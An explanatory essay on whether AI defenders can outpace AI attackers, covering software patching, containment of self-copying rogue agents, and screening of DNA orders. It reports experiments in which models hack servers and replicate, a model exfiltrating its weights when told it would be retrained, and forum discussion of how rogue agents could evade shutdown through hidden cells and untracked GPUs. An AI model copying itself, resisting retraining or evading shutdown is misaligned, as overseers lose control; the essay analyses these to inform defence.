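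Software owners have failed to install available patches before. On 25 January 2003 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and cash machines and airline bookings failed as a result. The worm sent itself to random addresses, which took almost no effort, so unpatched machines were not protected by being hard to find.

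### The patch as a lesson

Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. This takes less skill than discovering a flaw in unfamiliar code, so an agent can reach the required skill level earlier. Against such an agent, the defenders' head start is the time between the patch's release and a working attack, rather than the seven months. If the number of unpatched machines halves every two months, about 92,000 of 100,000 are still vulnerable a week after the patch comes out.

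Open-source projects are especially exposed because they usually repair flaws in public, where attackers can see the changes. Commercial software makers can bundle many repairs into one update and say little about them, but a patient attacker can still study the update.

Disclosure rules are meant to balance this danger against the opposite one, that a maker with no deadline may never repair the flaw. The industry's custom was to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that came sooner. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, shortens the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The argument for a shorter window is that somebody else may find the flaw while its finder keeps quiet. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported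 it. The argument against it is that a deadline doesn't give maintainers more hours to work on a patch. A project that takes 60 days to patch a serious flaw would have met the old deadline, but under the new one its users are exposed to a published flaw for a month.

### Why the defence may win in the long run

The optimists could still be right, because their claim is about where the race ends. Their best argument is that repairs last. A lead in detecting agents stops helping once agents learn to hide better, but a flaw that defenders remove in 2026 is unavailable to every later agent, however capable. A temporary lead can therefore make software permanently stronger and raise the level of capability that a trailing agent needs to attack it.

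That leads to safety only if the stock of flaws is finite and defenders can find and fix most of them, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. One can estimate defenders' progress from how often separate searches find the same flaw. If two independent searches of a program find 100 flaws each and have 50 in common, the program probably holds about 200. If they have only 5 in common, it probably holds about 2,000. By VulnCheck's count, duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. Garrity presents this as a failure, since other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's findings sat in a queue. The rise could also mean that finders were starting to exhaust the easier flaws, but it isn't strong evidence for that, because finders who use similar models will find the same flaws even when many others remain.

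New code need not add to the stock of flaws as fast as it used to. A developer can run the best model over a program before releasing it, so the defender has the first chance to find each new flaw. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually.

Developers can also rule out whole classes of error. About two thirds of the public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard in November concerned *memory errors*, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it, or uses space it has already given up. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after Google began writing new code in such languages. The share fell even though most of the old code had not been rewritten, because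 flaws are concentrated in recent code and the old code improved as people found its bugs. AI could make full rewrites affordable too, though a rewrite can't remove a mistake in the design, such as a login check that accepts the wrong person.

AI can also write the patches. SecurityBrief US reports that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to draft them. In May, Anthropic said that customers of its Claude Security tool had used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In the programme's open-source work, maintainers had patched 97 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to persuade a volunteer to do it.

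If a phone or browser installs patches automatically, installation changes from a weakest-link task to something close to a best-shot one. In the left-hand column of the table, a two-week half-life leaves three out of 100,000 machines vulnerable. In the optimists' scenario, old code has few flaws left, new code has fewer, and patches reach almost everyone within days. An agent seven months behind the frontier would then find very little to attack.

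### Where the repairs don't reach

These improvements first reach software that is already in good shape. Many old devices have no automatic updates, and some no longer have a manufacturer to write patches. Even when a component is well maintained, fixes to it can be slow to reach these devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library's developers fixed it, but a router or medical device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it. If manufacturers release the update for 80% of devices and owners install it on 80% of those, 36% of all the devices remain vulnerable.

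Help for maintainers has the same bias. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the page for its unchecked reporting service, says the service suits projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since more reports would only overwhelm the others, but it means that a project with one exhausted volunteer gets the least from the best model. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was getting too many. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security, but these pay for model use, while the shortage is mostly of people's time.

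AI-written patches may ease that shortage, but somebody has to check them. The Hacker News cites research by the security firm Veracode in which AI introduced a security risk in roughly 44% of coding tasks. That figure is for code in general, and a patch with a narrow purpose and a good test may be much less likely to introduce one. A wrong patch can also break a working system, and owners who have experienced that tend to delay the next update.

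The stock of software flaws also may not be finite, because AI lets people write far more software, much of it without a security team or a scan before release. Removing every flaw from Firefox, for example, would not protect a clinic whose booking system somebody wrote in an afternoon.

### Fixing only what attackers use

Defenders who can't repair everything might wait to see which weaknesses attackers use. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore worked out when this is worthwhile. In their model, a defender faces many possible attacks and knows only roughly how much each would cost the attacker. In every round, the attacker takes the cheapest route still open, provided it is worth the cost, and the defender can then close it. The less the defender knows about which routes are cheap, the more it gains by starting with few defences and adding more where attacks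 occur. A firm that leaves known weaknesses open may therefore be acting rationally, though waiting is less attractive if repairs cost much more after an attack than before.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm has 20 flaws, each costs 10 to fix, and each successful attack costs 30. Fixing everything in advance costs 200. If attackers will use only four of the flaws, fixing each one only after it is attacked costs 4 × (30 + 10), or 160, which is cheaper. The firm should fix everything in advance only if it expects attacks on more than five flaws.

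The Glasswing data are weak evidence for waiting, because we would expect few attacks whether the programme was successful or unimportant. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two of them. But it can count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and Anthropic keeps most flaws secret until maintainers have had a chance to repair them.

Fast automated attackers change this calculation. Cheaper attacks make more flaws worth exploiting. If attackers would use 12 of the firm's 20 flaws, waiting costs 480. Speed raises the damage from each attack, since the firm learns nothing useful from a worm that takes over every vulnerable machine in ten minutes. The model also assumes that the defender always discovers the weak link after an attack, but an agent that stays hidden doesn't reveal it. AI may also make repairs cheaper. If a fix costs 1 instead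 of 10, the firm can fix everything for 20, while waiting for four attacks would cost 124.

All of these changes favour repairing in advance, so the advice to wait looks much weaker against a rogue agent than it did against the criminals of 2009. The advice about what to fix first still holds. A maintainer with 50 reports and a free weekend should still begin with the flaws that attackers are using or could easily use, and a quick, reliable way of identifying them would probably help her more than another thousand findings.

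### Does a better good AI settle it?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Time magazine in 2024 that smarter, good AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, much as societies rely on the police. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that having the better AI may not be enough where attacking is easier than defending.

LeCun's view holds up well for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from under 20% on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Defenders with the best model can find most of what a weaker agent would find, and find it sooner. But unlike a police force, which can go wherever the criminal goes, a defender's AI can't repair a machine without its owner's permission.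 The two sides disagree more about how much of the repair AI will be free to carry out than about how good it will be. Where a software maker can write, test and install a patch without waiting for anyone, having the better AI may be almost enough for defence.

Six months into Glasswing, Anthropic had had more chance than anyone to test the idea. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that its partners had found many flaws but conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". That day it launched a programme that offers its best models and on-site engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

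## Shutting down an agent that copies itself

OpenAI could end the July attack by stopping test runs on its own machines, because the agents had never moved anywhere else. If an agent copies itself onto other people's computers, no single owner can switch off every copy. Defenders may then aim for *removal*, where no copy survives anywhere, or *containment*, where the copies stay too few and too poor to do serious harm.

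Removal is a weakest-link task. Every country, hosting firm and machine owner with a copy has to delete it, because a single remaining copy can replicate again. Containment is closer to a total-effort task, because shutting down any copy, wherever it runs, reduces the agent's computing power.

Suppose an agent has N copies and defenders find each one with probability f, independently of the rest. Then

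expected survivors = N × (1 − f)

P(no survivors) = fᴺ

For a thousand copies, this gives:

| Chance of finding each copy | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Defenders who find 99% of the copies cut the agent's resources a hundredfold but almost certainly fail to remove it. If the copies all hide in the same way, so that a search finds all of them or none, a search with a 99% chance of finding any given copy removes the agent 99% of the time. But an agent that expects a search has a reason to hide its copies in different ways.

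### What agents have managed to copy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, its harness and the software required to run them.

Early tests covered parts of an agent's ability to copy itself. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study in which Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues tested 32 models. Eleven copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". One open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts in Pan's tests, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, measured the required skills separately, such as obtaining computing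 power and getting weights out of a developer's systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, but RepliBench did not require it to complete them all in sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy. The researchers had built each server's web application with a single, easy flaw, which the agent had to find for itself. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

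| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Its own | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into a weak server and install a model there, not whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The trend is still striking, because Anthropic released Opus 4 only nine months before Opus 4.6.

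The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. These refusals offer limited protection, because they were inconsistent and users can train the model not to refuse.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a server in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. Each new copy attacked the next server through a different flaw. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it. This single run shows only that such a chain is possible. In the controlled tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. An agent with one try at each server would complete all three steps in about one of every thousand chains.

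Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and worms have copied themselves between computers for decades. But the worm of January 2003 had only one way in, so a single patch could stop every copy, whereas the agent that went from Canada to India used three ways in. That worm also fitted into a single packet of data, while Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful graphics chips (GPUs) to run, so defenders can look for large transfers and busy GPUs.

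The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. They had no application firewall and no monitoring, and they stored login details where a real application rarely would. The agent also did not have to work out which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that an agent can reach, break into and run itself on, since few internet-facing machines have suitable GPUs.

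A frontier-size model would also have to get its weights out of the developer's systems or recreate them, and it would then need far more hardware, possibly specialised. Air and colleagues do not expect these barriers to last, because an agent could train a smaller model to imitate it or switch to another model. Anthropic has run its own tests since their paper appeared in May. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models replicated from start to finish in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed.

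There is less evidence that models would copy themselves without prompting than that they are able to. In one experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, although the models' measured ability to copy themselves had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that rogue agents have already broken into systems and out of test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

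### From one copy to many

A copying agent spreads if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for an infection R. For an agent,

R = a × p × T

where a is the number of suitable machines that a copy finds and tries each day, p is its chance of setting up a working copy on each, and T is the number of days it runs before someone stops it.

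For Qwen3.6-27B, p is one third. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to notice an intruder, which can serve as T. With these values, R is above 1 if each copy finds more than one suitable machine every 3.3 days. If defenders cut T to one day, each copy has to find more than three a day to keep R above 1. Making a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, so the supply of machines probably limits the spread more than copying speed does.

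Partial improvements help here. Patching lowers a, better-guarded networks lower p, and faster detection lowers T. If defenders halve all three, R falls to an eighth of its former value. The gain is smaller if the agent learns to stick to badly run networks, because R depends on the machines it actually tries.

If good containment keeps R below 1 for long enough, the running copies die out. But weights can remain on a disk, where they send no messages and use no GPU, and somebody may start them again years later.

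Defenders also gain nothing by hunting for the weights of an open-weight model, because the agent can download them again. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, without anyone suggesting it. Defenders can still remove the rest of the agent, including its instructions, its notes and any stolen passwords or money, and these may be most of what makes it dangerous.

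In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers verified deletion of a closed model an unsolved problem. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even a developer that had deleted them all could not prove it to a rival state.

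### The argument of 2024

In 2024 several researchers on the AI Alignment Forum discussed *autonomous replication and adaptation*, by which they meant an agent's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and adjust to attempts to shut it down. They seemed to disagree sharply about whether people could stop such an agent.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, did not find the threat compelling for models of roughly human ability. He argued that rogue copies would have to operate on the fringes of society while people hunted them and, to stay relevant, improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories did with far less computing power. Growing larger would make them easier to detect and shut down. He conceded that it would be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power. He worried more about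 the millions of models that people would deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre for AI Safety, replied that people might not react at all before a disaster, partly because rules against rogue agents would also burden legitimate developers. He expected an agent to persist like an endemic virus if it could hide on laptops and get help from some humans. Donald Hobson suggested that rogue copies might even have more computing power than the laboratories, because they could steal it.

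Hjalmar Wijk, of METR, thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be "quite tough". He pointed to the many untracked GPUs that people can buy or rent with minimal identity checks. An agent with money could hire people to buy GPUs in shops, set up sham start-ups to order them, and house them in ordinary offices or with firms that ask few questions. If a group of countries cracked down, the agent could still operate in others with laxer rules. It might also divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, so that finding one would not lead to the next. Wijk noted that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks completely, even at great expense.

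Yet Wijk agreed with Ngo that people could limit the scale of rogue operations. He did not expect the agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, or to compete with legitimate firms that had many more. Ngo was mostly talking about containment and Wijk about removal. Both can be right, because an agent can survive in a country with lax hosting rules without gaining many resources.

Hobson's suggestion matters because stolen computing power could undo the handicap that containment relies on, but the suggestion looks weak for now. According to Barnett, a few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so an agent that took over most of the world's other computers would gain little that could run a large model.

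Ngo argued that if governments could slow down the AI laboratories once they decided AI was becoming too dangerous, they could also throttle rogue agents. Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thought that cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories. He guessed that having capable AIs at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

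The compute handicap protects people only while the laboratories keep advancing. If they stop, an agent that is L months behind and improves at a fraction g of their former pace catches up after L/g months. With a six-month lag, that takes ten years at a twentieth of the old pace, but only one year at half of it. A long pause therefore makes containment harder, because defenders have to limit how fast the agent improves as well as how large it grows.

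Segerie also feared that natural selection would make the surviving agents steadily more capable and harder to shut down. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on the simplest version of this, because an agent that copies its weights file makes a perfect copy and so replicates without evolving. Copies can still differ in their instructions and notes. Segerie expected most of the improvement to come from open-source developers finding cheaper ways to run capable agents, rather than from selection.

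### What a copy costs to run

In 2024 Greenblatt imagined a rogue frontier model whose weights might take up five terabytes and which would need eight to twelve servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models now at about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of five to eight dollars an hour for two H100s and one to two dollars for an older A100, which can run Qwen3.6-27B. At those prices, the monthly rent is roughly as follows.

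| Model | Hardware | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $700–1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | $3,700–5,800 |
| Top open model, 1 terabyte | 16 H100s | $29,000–47,000 |
| Greenblatt's frontier model, 5 terabytes | 64–96 H100s | $117,000–280,000 |

A small criminal business could pay any of the first three amounts, so cost alone will not shut down an agent. The argument that self-hosting is too expensive for a rogue agent has weakened since 2024.

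It still has some force for containment, because an agent can grow only if it earns more than it spends on renting hardware. If it sells honest work, it competes with firms that run better models on cheaper hardware, and competition among those firms pushes the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing. A capability lead does help defenders here, because customers have less reason to pay for a trailing model's work as the best legitimate models improve. Fraud and theft don't depend on customers, although the criminals Herley describes found it difficult to turn stolen access into money.

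The handicap is far larger for training a model than for running one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but only a few to run afterwards. If training takes 10,000 GPUs a hundred days, an agent left with sixteen would need 171 years, even if it could train efficiently on so few. So a contained agent can keep running its current model indefinitely, but it can't build a frontier successor.

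That barrier also weakens as methods improve. According to the estimates Barnett cites, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After three years of progress, the 171 years would fall to about six years at a factor of 3, or two months at a factor of 10. The remnant would then be building a model three years behind the laboratories' own, but that model might still be above a danger threshold.

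### Asking renters who they are

If an agent rents its computers, the simplest way to contain it is for cloud firms to refuse to rent to it. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and many proposals would make cloud firms do the same. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal did not cover American customers, and identity checks are weak against an agent if a human is willing to sign up on its behalf. Checks were also patchy at the time of the forum discussion. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without showing identification.

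MIRI has proposed a much stricter system. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a treaty that would require the owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register it with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would monitor its use. But 16 H100s are just enough to hold a top open model, so an unregistered cluster of that size could run a rogue copy of one. The treaty leaves this gap because it is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training. Barnett accepts that restraining a dangerous model after its release would mean monitoring even small clusters, which might be prohibitively difficult. He would rather limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, since they could rent from large data centres instead, and have new chips report their location.

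These measures are worth having even if they don't reach every supplier. Suppose an agent earns $75 an hour by running a model on 16 H100s, which it rents for $50 an hour. It can save the $25 profit towards another cluster. If 95% of suppliers start checking identities and the others double their prices, the rent rises to $100 and the agent loses $25 an hour. The agent can still avoid removal by using the remaining 5% of suppliers, but it can't grow at that price. However, identity checks don't prevent it from stealing computing power.

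### Strategy-stealing

Containment leaves the agent with a small share of the world's resources, so it matters whether that share would stay small. The best general argument that it would is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He considers a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy that gains about as much.

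The result follows by symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much money as the unaligned AI. If that AI invests its money cleverly, each group can have an aligned AI make the same investments and pay the profits to people. Every group then ends up with as much influence as the unaligned AI, and humans together keep 99% of the total. The majority can do even better by forbidding or preventing what the minority is trying to do.

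Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, though he does not think it is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build aligned AI, which they would need to copy the strategy. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai added that even people with an aligned AI that defers to them may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

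Saving is another exception. If the unaligned AI spends everything on long-run influence and humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of that influence rises from 1% to about 9%. People could live with this loss, and Christiano suggests that a majority might recover it, for example by taxing savers.

Three of his other exceptions concern harms that need only one successful attack. People are fragile, so an AI that doesn't care about them could gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. A minority could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything. And an agent that doesn't mind the risk of catastrophe can use productive but dangerous methods that a careful majority would avoid. In each of these cases, copying the agent's strategy doesn't help the defenders. Defenders with 99 times an agent's resources can earn back a million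 dollars it steals, but making threats of their own won't bring back people it has killed.

Christiano had no strong view on how serious the bargaining problem is and was fairly unworried by recklessness. He also pointed out that AI systems may be the fragile ones, since they depend on complicated infrastructure that people may be able to switch off. This is true of an agent that needs a working data centre, but that dependence restrains the agent only if it wants to survive. His argument is a good reason to expect a contained agent to stay poor, but it gives much less assurance about what a poor agent can do.

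### Leaving a few copies alive

People who favour containment can reply that a handful of surviving copies would be a nuisance at most. Barnett accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely while being far from capable of large-scale harm. The reply is sound for harms that require many copies, since ten copies can't corner the market in GPUs or outdo a laboratory's research.

But containment limits only the number of copies, not what each copy can do. Each harm takes a minimum number of copies, and the copies that survive a shutdown are harmless only if there are too few of them for any harm within their ability. For some harms, one copy is enough. The attacks on Firefox that GLM 5.3 produced cost roughly 1,000 dollars each, about as much as renting sixteen H100s for a day. If defenders shut down 999 of a thousand copies, the remaining one could still produce such an attack.

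Surviving rogue copies that were harmless when defenders stopped looking for them may also become more capable by downloading each new open-weight model, and they need only a single cluster to do this. Defenders who settle for containment therefore have to keep checking which capability thresholds the newest open-weight model has crossed, even if the number of rogue copies hasn't changed.

If the defenders concluded that a remnant was too dangerous to leave, they would have to try to remove it after all. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures for doing this, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions to disable electronics on the ground. Such measures would also disable many of the defenders' own AI systems, so the defenders would lose much of their lead. A copy might still survive, since some data centres are shielded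 against electromagnetic pulses.

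## Engineered pathogens: screening DNA orders and making vaccines

A single surviving copy of a rogue agent would matter most if it could start a pandemic, because a pathogen keeps spreading without help from whoever released it. The 1918 influenza pandemic, caused by a natural virus, killed 50 to 100 million people, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Someone who set out to engineer a pathogen might produce a worse one, or nothing that works.

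Defences against engineered pathogens fall under all three rules. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous orders, but this is a weakest-link defence because one careless supplier can fill the orders that the others refuse. Designing a vaccine or drug is best-shot, because everyone can copy a design that works. Protective equipment, clean indoor air and vaccination itself depend on total effort. A capability lead should therefore help most with designing vaccines, but design took up very little of the wait for a Covid-19 vaccine.

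### Thirty-eight suppliers

Biology laboratories often order DNA online. Many suppliers screen these orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this screening by trying to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. It placed the orders in the name of an organisation that does no laboratory experiments and asked for delivery to an office with no laboratory space. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped fragments. Only one recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, quotes the researchers' conclusion that nearly all screening practices in October 2023 failed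 to reject "lightly disguised orders".

Thirteen of the suppliers belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily and handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Twelve of the thirteen shipped the DNA. Most synthesis was therefore already nominally screened, but the screening caught very little. Esvelt, who designed the test, says in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that obtaining this DNA without authorisation should be "exceedingly hard".

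The test is three years old, and suppliers may have improved since. It also used one kind of customer and few kinds of sequence, so it can't show which part of the screening most needs repair. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a broader test, planned for 2024 and 2025, that varies the customers and the riskiness of the sequences and covers how suppliers follow up suspicious orders. Even if someone obtains a fragment of a virus's DNA, turning it into a virus still takes skilled laboratory work.

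In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the order through. If a refusal has no consequences, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 81%. If the first refusal brings an investigation that stops the buyer, the chance of success stays at 28%. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed every time.

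This explains another of their targets, "strategic ambiguity", meaning that nobody should be able to work out easily which suppliers would let an order through. Herley's point about cybercrime applies here too, since a weak link is much less useful to an attacker who can't find it. But ambiguity is a weak defence if an agent can compare everything that hundreds of suppliers have published. Prompt reporting of refused orders seems a stronger protection, because it makes each attempt risky.

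### A patch for the screening software

Screening DNA orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences works best when the dangerous sequence resembles a known one. The Scientist's *It’s not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar while keeping its dangerous function.

In October 2025, Science published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led from Microsoft. Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs. The programs did well on the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. After the researchers worked with the software's developers on a patch, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to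 still work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study doesn't establish how many of them would have been dangerous.

The patch is encouraging because it shows where a capability lead can help with a weakest-link task. As with other software flaws, one good team can write the repair, but the patch does nothing at a supplier that doesn't install it or doesn't screen at all. Suppliers share a few programs, so they share the same weaknesses, and before the patch many of them would have missed the same orders. Customer checks are a useful second barrier because they can fail for different reasons. A person can still question an order from an office with no laboratory when the program fails to flag the protein.

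NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing how they work. A supplier could then recognise a sequence as AI-designed and look at it more closely. This covers only designs from tools that add the watermark, so it is also a weakest-link defence, with the makers of design tools as the links.

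### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the United States is the only one of the three jurisdictions considered here with a binding screening policy. The policy, which the White House issued on 5 November, binds only buyers who receive federal money for life-science research. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers, along with *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The policy takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027.

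NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several strengths of the policy. Suppliers must check their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also stage mock attacks to test suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' word. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

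The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. The suppliers that stay out are probably the least careful, so the policy has the same problem as a security product that reaches every network except the badly guarded ones. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further doubts that experts expressed to *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will have the money to do its part.

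Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither has passed. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announces an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen orders, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

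The European Union has no binding rule on screening DNA orders, only a proposal. The European Commission put forward the first Biotech Act in December 2025. It includes biosecurity measures and describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". According to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026. The European Parliament's vote in November was on a companion directive about releasing modified microbes, as Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) explains, and did not make screening compulsory. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three options: voluntary guidance, conditions on EU research funding and procurement, and a mandatory rule for everyone. The American policy relies on funding conditions.

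Britain relies on the UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from October 2024, which is addressed to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. The government calls the guidance voluntary, and it doesn't oblige suppliers to screen. In August 2026 ministers were considering changing the law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

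National rules can still affect foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if suppliers must screen orders to sell in the American market, many foreign ones will screen without a treaty. But this requirement would give no incentive to a supplier with no American customers.

### Two days to design a vaccine, two years to deliver it

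Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a vaccine within two days, but the other stages took much longer.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making trial doses, up to the first injection | 13 January–16 March 2020 | 63 |
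| Early trials, up to the start of the large trial | 16 March–27 July 2020 | 133 |
| Large trial and US authorisation | 27 July–18 December 2020 | 144 |
| Manufacture and delivery at scale, until about half the world had a full course of some Covid-19 vaccine | 18 December 2020–end of 2021 | 378 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 720. If it had also halved the time for making trial doses and running the early trials, it would have saved 100 days, or 14%. Getting a vaccine 100 days sooner can save a great many lives in a pandemic, but most of the wait would have remained.

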